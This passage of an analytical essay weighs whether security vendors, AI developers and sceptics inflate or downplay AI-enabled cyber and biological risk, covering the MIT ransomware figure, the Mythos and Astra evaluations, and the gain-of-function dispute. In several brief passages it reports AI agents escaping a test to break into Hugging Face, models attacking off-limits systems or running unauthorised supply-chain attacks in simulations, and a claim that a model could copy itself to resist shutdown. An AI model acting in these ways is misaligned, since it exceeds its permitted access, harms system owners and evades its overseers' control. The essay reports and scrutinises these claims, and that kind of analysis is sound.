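Techzine reported a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and the company was funding the collaboration. The word "board" is misleading. An undated list on the company's website shows Siegel and Debayan Gupta, a cryptography professor who was not an author of the paper, on its *Technical Advisory Board*. Technical advisers give advice and lend their names, but they don't control a company as a board of directors does. Whether Safe Security paid its advisers is unclear. Still, Siegel was the paper's lead author, and the title page gave his MIT posts without mentioning his advisory role. It did identify two co-authors as company employees, so an attentive reader could tell that a vendor had helped write the paper.

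Companies also pay for most of the centre's research. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us* lists ordinary membership at $45,000 a year and a higher tier at $120,000, which lets members take part in research projects "of mutual interest". The page does not name Safe Security, so the size of any payment from the company is unknown.

The MIT connection was useful for Safe Security's marketing. Its press release *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors* advertised algorithms "co-developed with MIT". Safe Security's product gives a company a running score of its cyber risk and estimates what an attack might cost. The working paper recommended automated risk quantification, the same kind of product, and the footnote led to Safe Security's blog. Most of the paper's other recommendations, such as automatic patching and better human oversight,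 would not have particularly benefited Safe Security.

### Seven months in circulation

At a members' conference in May 2025, the centre's other director, Stuart Madnick, said that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *MIT CAMS AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary* introduced the figure with "Not surprisingly". Baxi spoke the same day on a panel that Siegel moderated. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar reported it under the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

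In November 2025, after Beaumont's criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said that its main points were that criminals were using AI more in ransomware attacks, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This summary is hard to reconcile with a paper that had 80 percent in its subtitle. The paper gave its figure for AI use to two decimal places, which would not have been possible if researchers still had to find a way to measure it.

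MIT Sloan also had an article about the research on its website, and gave it a blander title. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* now has an editor's note explaining that references to the paper were removed. The TechRadar journalist who had reported the claim also reported its collapse, without mentioning the earlier article.

No revised version seems to have come out. In May 2026, the editor's note still described the paper as "being updated". The next month, in the conference programme *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems* (2026), the centre described more than a dozen current projects, none of which was a new count of AI ransomware.

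A vendor and a famous university published a number with no measurement behind it, and journalists and at least one senior academic repeated it. Hutchins sees the case as part of a growing trend of technology companies disguising marketing as research. He may be right, but one notorious paper can't show how many vendor reports are as bad. It also doesn't show whether the authors knew the number was worthless or had convinced themselves it was sound, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would allow.

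It also provides very little evidence about AI attacks. The estimate is worthless, so it doesn't show whether AI played a part in very few ransomware attacks in 2024 or in quite a lot. Another study from the same centre drew on more than 70 documented AI-related incidents of all kinds from 2023 to 2025, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025). Many attacks leave no public record of the tools used, so 70 is closer to a minimum than a total, but it gives some idea of how little documented evidence there was.

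Such numbers are still attractive. In October 2026 CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, a headline very like the old one. Criminals had much better AI by then, so a high figure was more plausible than in 2024. But "linked to" could mean anything from polishing a ransom note to running the whole attack.

### Bias in more careful reports

Vendor reports can mislead even when every fact in them is right. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined about 700 public reports on cyber threats from roughly a decade, 629 of them from commercial firms and the rest from independent research centres. It measured how often the firms covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who are frequent targets but can seldom afford expensive protection. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 discussed such an attack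 and only 22 made it their main subject. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay concluded that commercial reports are partly advertising, and that scholars who rely on them see a truncated sample of what attackers do.

Deibert has an interest in this finding too, since he directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates attacks on civil society. But the reports are public, so anyone can repeat the count, which nobody could do with the MIT figure. They found that vendors paid most attention to threats against potential customers and therefore understated the danger to everyone else, which is a different bias from simple exaggeration. If that pattern holds for AI, vendor reports would overrepresent AI attacks on banks and large companies, and might well miss AI scams against pensioners.

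Surveys of cybercrime losses have a separate problem, which is that their estimates tend to be too high. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), by two Microsoft researchers, explains why. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the total depends on a handful of answers that nobody verifies. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million. Each answer represents 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 government survey of identity theft, two respondents gave answers that would have added about $37 billion if the analysts had kept them.

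Even a vendor that commissions a survey in good faith will probably get an alarming number, and it has little commercial reason to look for the error. The results also depend on who is asked. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) reported a survey by the vendor Semperis that found attackers exploiting companies' own AI systems. The respondents were organisations that had already suffered disruptive ransomware attacks, so their answers may be a good guide to what a bad attack is like, but not to how likely one is.

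### Vendors who play AI down

Security vendors' own researchers keep telling people to calm down, so selling fear cannot fully explain what vendors say about AI attacks. At a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026, Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at the email security vendor Proofpoint, called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense" and said the data did not support it (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

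Her examples were mostly of criminals doing worse with AI. A group that Proofpoint tracks as TA4903 used to send convincing emails in the name of US government bodies. Since it started using AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. Proofpoint also keeps finding AI-written malware that doesn't run, or that does something different from what its comments describe. In August 2026 attackers used language models to write code exploiting three browser flaws, working from the published notes on the fixes. The code often didn't work properly and made so much noise that defenders could easily spot it.

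These are real cases, but Proofpoint may have an unrepresentative sample of its own. Botched AI work, such as an email with a blank body, is easier to recognise than a good AI-written email, which looks like any other good email. Researchers who identify AI by its mistakes will therefore overestimate how often it makes them. Larson also granted that AI had made campaigns faster and larger and known flaws easier to exploit, which is uplift even if the attacks are no cleverer.

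Larson's conclusion was not obviously bad for business either. She told the audience that defence "is going to remain the same", which should reassure an established vendor's customers and be unwelcome to start-ups selling new products for AI attacks. That doesn't make her wrong, any more than Safe Security's product made Siegel wrong, but it means a vendor's reassurance is only partly a statement against interest, which is a claim that works against the person who makes it.

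### The official reports of autumn 2026

Several government agencies, which have no products to sell, reported more AI-assisted attacks that autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) gave details of the NCSC's November warning. Attackers had been pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is close to Larson's advice, though the NCSC was more worried than he was.

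Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

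Three agencies in three countries are unlikely to have shared a sales motive, so the charge against vendors isn't a reason to dismiss their reports. But the agencies aren't fully independent of vendors, because they learn about many attacks from victims and the security firms that victims hire. The Japanese figures also count breaches, not uses of AI. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a newly discovered flaw in a popular product could cause a similar jump without any use of AI.

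*The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) offers a way to test such warnings. Sean Lawson, who has studied exaggeration in American cybersecurity debates, criticised a post that the AI critic Gary Marcus had published the day before, on 22 October. Marcus had listed attacks on banks, breaches in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and deepfakes as signs of a single growing threat. Lawson called this conflation, because it merges several threats into one that looks larger and is harder to respond to.

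Marcus had also written that AI agents "may have" helped with an attack on the refrigerators of French supermarkets on 11 October. Lawson found that the linked Wikipedia article didn't mention AI agents. Politico's experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly left exposed to the internet. Lawson called the hedged wording strategic ambiguity, because it leaves readers to make the accusation themselves. Lawson called it appropriation to raise fears of AI with a frightening event that had some other cause, and also objected to the determinism of experts who tell the public what it "should absolutely expect".

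Lawson was right about the refrigerators. But anyone who relaxed because of the essay would have made a mistake, because the agencies issued their warnings within about six weeks. Marcus's forecast of more trouble held up better than his evidence for it. Lawson's checklist helps readers identify weakly supported claims, but such claims can still turn out to be true. The essay also shows that people other than vendors can inflate threats, since Marcus was arguing for wider regulation of AI and had no security product to sell. Lawson also has an audience to please, and asks readers in the essay to consider a paid subscription.

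The official warnings have mixed results on the same checklist. The NCSC described particular methods and denied that they were new, so it is hard to accuse it of conflation or vagueness. Japan's figures are precise about the breaches but vague about AI, which fits one of Lawson's descriptions of strategic ambiguity, a concrete harm of uncertain origin. This is a reason to treat them as good evidence of a surge in break-ins but weaker evidence of its cause.

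Bitdefender's account of the 3AM attacks is more informative than the MIT percentage or Beaumont's claim that AI ransomware doesn't exist, because Baciu tried to separate what the person did from what the agent did. A credible national figure would require the same analysis of a large, unbiased sample of attacks. Competing security firms hold most of the records and have little commercial reason to pool them.

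## The charge that AI developers exaggerate the danger of their own models

Critics offer two explanations for why an AI developer would exaggerate the danger of its own product, even though warnings might seem likely to hurt sales. Some say the warnings are a way to advertise how powerful the model is, since a model that can break into a bank could presumably do much of the bank's programming too. Newspapers then repeat the warnings for free. Others say the warnings frighten politicians into passing laws that small firms struggle to comply with, which leaves the large developer that asked for the laws with fewer competitors. This is regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes regulation to serve itself.

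The two explanations predict different behaviour. A developer that exaggerates danger to advertise should sound most alarmed about its own newest model, around its launch, and should have something to sell to the people it alarms. A developer that exaggerates danger to get favourable rules should emphasise the danger of everybody's models, and lobby for laws that it can afford to obey but its rivals can't.

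### Sacks and the rules Anthropic supported

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

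The quarrel was probably about Senate Bill 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more about their work and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was slow. He also said simple rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups.

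Those thresholds matter to the charge because they change which firms bear the cost of regulation. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026. If the law exempts firms as small as the start-up, only Anthropic pays the $5 million.

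Sacks repeated the accusation that August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much the same answer as Clark. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports Amodei's claim that the company tries to slow down the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many rules it has favoured exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Anyone can check these exemptions in the text of the laws. They answer the accusation fairly well for start-ups, but less well for companies that give away large models, which may spend enough on training to fall under the rules while earning little from the models. Legislators could also lower the thresholds in later laws.

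Sacks has interests here too. Venture capitalists make money when start-ups do well, and the administration he served disliked state AI laws. His broader objection was that any regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with models queuing for approval. That argument is about the burden of regulation, and its strength doesn't depend on anything Anthropic has said about danger.

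Kahn also reports a complaint that fits poorly with the idea that warnings serve as advertising. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business harder for AI companies. Anthropic may have gained while the industry lost, but anyone who believes this has to explain why the warnings didn't put off Anthropic's own customers. A company that frightens a government also can't control how it responds. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a restriction that a company would be unlikely to seek for its own benefit.

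### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos and what it kept back

The charge that developers exaggerate danger as a form of advertising got its main test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public, mainly citing its hacking ability. The company said that Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found serious flaws in every widely used operating system and browser. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did.

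The announcement did read partly like an advertisement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, opened by calling the model the company's most capable yet and describing "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks".

Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws because over 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed and the details would have helped attackers. It also did not disclose how often Mythos reported a flaw that wasn't there, an omission that Schneier and David Lie pointed out in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. That figure would not have helped attackers. A model that finds hundreds of real flaws is frightening if it raises few false alarms, but if it raises thousands, an attacker still needs an expert to sort through them. Schneier and Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel", though they also thought holding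 the model back was evidence of seriousness.

### Who objected

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, and OpenAI itself largely began the practice. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it later that year without any disaster. OpenAI now takes much the same approach that Altman criticised. Soon after the Mythos announcement, it said that its own GPT-5.4-Cyber would not go on general release either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company began in 2026 to release its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders".

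Gary Marcus made three objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*: Anthropic had switched off one of the protections that a real attacker would face, freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," Marcus wrote. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he also recommended a sceptical thread by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI and security, as support for thinking the model was "probably not as bad as they say". Khlaaf works for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and Marcus has built a following by challenging AI companies' claims. But although Marcus thought the announcement was overblown, he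 praised Anthropic's restraint and demanded government oversight of releases, the kind of regulation that Sacks thought the exaggeration was meant to bring about.

Security staff who defend real networks were divided. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that finding flaws had never been the problem, because companies already have "a pile of them that we just don't fix", and that Mythos did nothing about criminals who trick employees into letting them in. Contrast sells software security, so he isn't neutral either. Zach Lewis, who does the same job at a university in St Louis and has nothing to sell, was worried that people with little coding experience could now send an AI agent to do the work. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both views, along with a suggestion from the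 venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that Anthropic might simply lack the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. His suggestion was plausible, because Anthropic was having frequent outages and limiting customers' use at busy times.

Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". He also said that security chiefs and vendors have an incentive to stress the worst outcome. Anthropic's warning therefore served the interests of many of the people journalists called to assess it.

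### The same flaws with cheaper models

The most influential objection was an experiment described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave small, cheap models that anyone can download or rent the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one fully worked out a much subtler flaw that had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself. Fort writes for AISLE, a company that sells such a system.

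The experiment left out most of the work, because the models only had to read the few lines that contained the flaw, not the vast amount of code in an operating system. The question about OpenBSD even specified which comparison to examine and what kind of number might break it. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that cheap models could find and exploit the flaws on their own, but many who quoted the result were less careful.

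A reader then ran a test that Fort hadn't. He gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test three times on each of six models, and its published results show that they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. If a model often reports flaws in corrected code, then its reporting a real flaw is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. To its credit, AISLE added these results to the original article. Schneier and Lie had complained that Anthropic would not disclose the same information, false alarms, about Mythos.

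*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), describes a stricter attempt. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave several models the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of the models, which included the best that Anthropic and OpenAI then offered to the public, identified either flaw in any trial. However, Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that Niels Provos, a security engineer, replicated findings like those of Mythos with two publicly available Claude models by building better software around them. These results give some support to Fort's general point about systems, but not to the claim that any cheap model could do what Mythos did.

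The same review notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE. In a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, he went further than in his essay with Lie, and the review says his main evidence was AISLE's research. If he does advise AISLE, the most quoted independent critic had a commercial link to the most quoted independent experiment, and few readers knew about it.

### What outsiders found

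The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests on separate hacking puzzles and on a "range", a simulated company network that the model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that the range would take a person 20 hours. Other results came from OpenAI's next model, from a benchmark called ExploitBench, and from programmers who ran Mythos on their own code.

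| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level puzzles, first report | 73 percent solved | No model could solve them before April 2025 |
| AISI's expert-level puzzles, later report | 68.6 percent | OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 71.4 percent |
| AISI's simulated network | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Anthropic's previous best model: 16 steps on average |
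| ExploitBench: complete takeovers from 41 known browser flaws | 16 to 18 | GPT-5.5: 1 or 2 |
| curl, a very widely used and closely checked program | 1 minor flaw | AISLE's system, run afterwards: 6 more |
| Firefox, security bugs fixed in April 2026 | 271 | All other sources: 152 |

Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had expected a long list from Mythos and called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" when he got one item. The Firefox figure is harder to dismiss as marketing, because programmers would not fix 271 bugs just to please a supplier. The two results are compatible, since curl is a small program that every major AI scanner had already checked, while Firefox is far larger.

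Anthropic's claims therefore held up only in part. Mythos was much better than other models at turning flaws into working attacks, but its lead in general hacking lasted only weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts the gap between the two models within the margin of error, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale to the public. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, compared AISI's test of Mythos to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI also cautioned that its test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

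That comparison was soon out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, and that a newer version of Mythos then became the first model to complete every attack simulation AISI had. If developers' warnings were mostly exaggeration, a government tester like AISI should have kept finding less capability than they advertised, but it kept finding more than it had itself expected.

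### OpenAI gives the same warning

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

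Three weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged defenders to use "cyber-capable AI", which some of the signatories sell, and urged governments to help pay for it. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter contained no deadlines or binding commitments, so signing it committed the companies to very little. By the standard that Altman had applied to Anthropic in April, the letter was also fear-based marketing. Its warning was still fairly accurate, given the attacks that British, Japanese and American agencies reported that autumn.

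On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. The security firm Irregular also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. For a while, OpenAI rated its own model as more dangerous than an outside tester did, as the charge predicts.

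AISI thought its next results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

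AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A criminal using the public version would face refusals and perhaps a security team. The test also had no human comparison group, so it did not measure uplift directly. Still, someone with no hacking skill would have got nowhere on that network without help, so an unrestricted copy of the model would supply nearly all of their ability.

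### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei gave his best-known warning, about biology, to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that unless developers and governments put safeguards in place, AI could within two to three years fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and so let many more people attempt a large attack. Anthropic was then a young company with a small share of the market, and the hearing was about how to regulate AI, so both versions of the charge apply.

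The three years ended in July 2026 with no publicly known large-scale biological attack that used AI. Some of what Amodei described happened by then or soon after. Developers had added safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic later published five cases of people using Claude for work that could contribute to biological weapons. One case involved an attempt to help bird flu adapt to mammals, and another may have involved a state or military research group. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes the cases but points out that in all of them AI provided faster access to knowledge, which does not replace laboratory work.

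It's hard to judge whether the forecast was right. Amodei gave a date but no measurable threshold. He also said the danger would arise if safeguards were lacking, and the developers then added them. The absence of an attack fits both a correct warning that people heeded and a false alarm. The case studies show that some people want this kind of help, though Anthropic chose and described the cases. Uplift trials are better evidence of how useful that help is.

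A newer forecast has similar problems. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the fear had some basis. But Ciaran Martin called the forecast "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the botnet would spread, survive or evade the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports this exchange and another, in which Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, said that people could not unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the best models run only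 on machines that are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost entirely in data centres. Coxon had given up a job over these worries and had no obvious sales motive, so the warning was probably sincere, but Tait's objection to the engineering behind it is strong.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Developers also have reasons to understate the danger of their models. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical than for one rated High. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and a lower rating would have saved it money. A company that describes a danger publicly and then releases the model also creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use in court. And each frightening result strengthens the case for the licensing system that Sacks feared, under which a developer might wait months for permission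 to sell its model.

These incentives and the incentive to exaggerate affect different claims, so they do not simply cancel out. A developer benefits from overstating what a model can do and from understating the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. OpenAI made claims about both in its September announcement. It rated Astra's capability as unprecedented, called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

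Four weeks later AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two findings may both be accurate, since the tests were different, but the unwelcome one came from outside the company. Outsiders had confirmed OpenAI's alarming claim about the model's capability, but they complicated its reassuring claim about the model's behaviour. Critics who look only for exaggerated danger will tend to miss claims that are too reassuring, which matter more to anyone deciding whether to let the model run on their computers.

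### When a warning is both sincere and profitable

Amodei may believe everything he says about Mythos and also know that the publicity is worth a lot of money. Asking which motive is the real one would then be pointless, but some evidence could still show how much the commercial motive influences what he says.

80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model, which would mean that its warning went against its financial interest. *Against credulous AI hype*, which disputes 80,000 Hours' broader case about Mythos, quotes the charity's own figures for Anthropic's annual rate of revenue, which had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement. By August the rate had more than doubled again. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, so this growth does not show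 that withholding it cost Anthropic nothing. If Andreessen was right about the shortage of computing power, however, Anthropic gave up little, because it could not have served the extra customers. The company's records of spare capacity that April would largely settle the matter, but outsiders have not seen them.

A company's conduct also offers evidence, which a press release can't, of whether it believes its models are dangerous. A firm that believes it has built a dangerous tool should guard it closely, but Fortune learned of Mythos before the launch because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doubted the danger, because the leak exposed information about the model rather than the model itself. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests real concern, since a pause delays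 products and impresses few customers.

A company's disclosures may be the best guide to its motives, because outsiders can see them. A company that mainly wants people to prepare, unlike one that is advertising, has strong reason to publish the rate of false alarms, the tests that its model failed and the point at which a cheaper model would have done as well, since defenders need to know which threats to ignore. Anthropic's omission of the false-alarm rate therefore counts against it, though it did give AISI early access and could not control what AISI would find.

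A friend of Marcus's thought that nobody could tell real concern from marketing, and that governments should therefore check developers' claims. AISI's work on Mythos and Astra shows that such checks can succeed without anyone knowing a chief executive's motives. But AISI could test those models before release, or with their safeguards off, only because the developers agreed.

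## The charge that sceptics play the risk down to protect their work

People who doubt that AI helps attackers much have interests too. If a government decides that the danger is serious, it will restrict something, perhaps virologists' experiments, the data biologists share, or the models companies give away. Experts may also find it hard to believe that a beginner with a chatbot can do what took them ten years to learn. In the debate over AI uplift, the charge is mostly a general suspicion of whole professions. The accusations that name and quote people come from an older dispute over gain-of-function research that involved some of the same biologists.

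### Virologists as judges of their own case

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it can do something new. Much of it is harmless, such as breeding drought resistance into plants, but in politics the phrase usually means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In 2012 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published papers on bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help countries prepare for a pandemic. Critics feared that terrorists would use the papers as blueprints, and later that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory.

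Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* covers the dispute over gain-of-function research up to late 2024. In 2014, after an anthrax scare at one government laboratory and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials at another, hundreds of scientists called for a proper assessment of the research's risks and benefits. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, responded on a podcast, "You cannot tell scientists what to work on", and announced a rival statement, which hundreds of others signed. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier was shown a calculation of the risks in 2015, he said, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

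In January 2023, with Congress preparing hearings, 156 scientists, including Goodrum and Lowen, published a fuller defence, *Virology under the Microscope*. They argued that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pandemic more likely, and that universities, funders and journals already reviewed the few that could. They credited gain-of-function work with showing that bird flu could adapt to mammals and that some bat coronaviruses threatened people. They accepted that some experiments are too risky to do, but thought decisions about oversight "should not be legislated" and that scientists with the relevant expertise should make them, with Congress supervising.

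The article's 156 authors filled three pages with disclosures. About thirty listed outside interests, mostly ties to drug and vaccine companies such as Moderna, Pfizer and Gilead, and most received NIH grants. Three journals of the American Society for Microbiology published the article, and the editors-in-chief of all three were among its authors. The company ties are probably the least important of these facts, since a vaccine maker doesn't obviously profit from ferret experiments. A working virologist's main interest is in being allowed to do the next experiment, which disclosure forms don't cover.

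Critics said virologists were judging their own case. Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist who co-founded the campaign group Biosafety Now, told Undark that "a group of insiders" had been making policies "where the goal is to not hinder research". Laura Kahn, a longtime critic of laboratory safety, said virologists should at least have asked whether their own field had caused Covid-19. In *More dodging and deflecting*, an essay for Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson cited a 2025 Nature article by Melanie Ott and two colleagues, who wrote that virologists were best placed to lead on safety guidelines, partly because they were "generally highly motivated to protect the field from reputational damage". Ott and her colleagues offered this motive as a reason to trust virologists, but Wain-Hobson found it worrying.

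The virologists replied that they know the work and its safeguards, and that people who don't make damaging mistakes. In 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate flu viruses that had been weakened for safe use. Lakdawala says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, but by then a call from the FBI had led her to hire a lawyer. Andrew Pekosz had to pause all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Both signed the 2023 statement, and they learned about bad regulation from the same experiences that gave them an interest in avoiding more of it. Other virologists pointed out that they would often be the first infected in an accident, which gives them a strong reason to want good safety rules.

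How much the rules have held back the field overall is harder to say. The New Atlantis reports that the federal committee reviewing the riskiest proposals did not appear to have rejected any outright. But an anonymous scientist told Undark that the committee turned down their proposal to study mutations already found in nature in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed since they applied for the grant in February 2022. Either way, delay seems to have done more damage than refusals.

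A few virologists admitted privately to The New Atlantis that prestigious journals may encourage risky laboratory experiments where a computer simulation would do. In 2024 a House subcommittee uncovered documents showing that a senior NIH aide had used private email to write to people who favoured a natural origin for Covid, so that public-records requests would not reach the messages. The documents are damning for the aide, but they are little evidence of what 156 other people believed.

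The accusers had interests too. Nickels and his Rutgers colleague Richard Ebright advised on a Senate bill that Nickels regarded as a de facto ban on the research, and Kahn had recently published a book on Covid.

### What carries over to AI

The dispute shows that scientists whose freedom is at stake will ask to regulate themselves, and that their fear of regulation can be realistic. When the US government issued new rules on risky pathogen research in 2026, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the aim was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter controls since 2014, thought the rules could turn out too permissive or too restrictive (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

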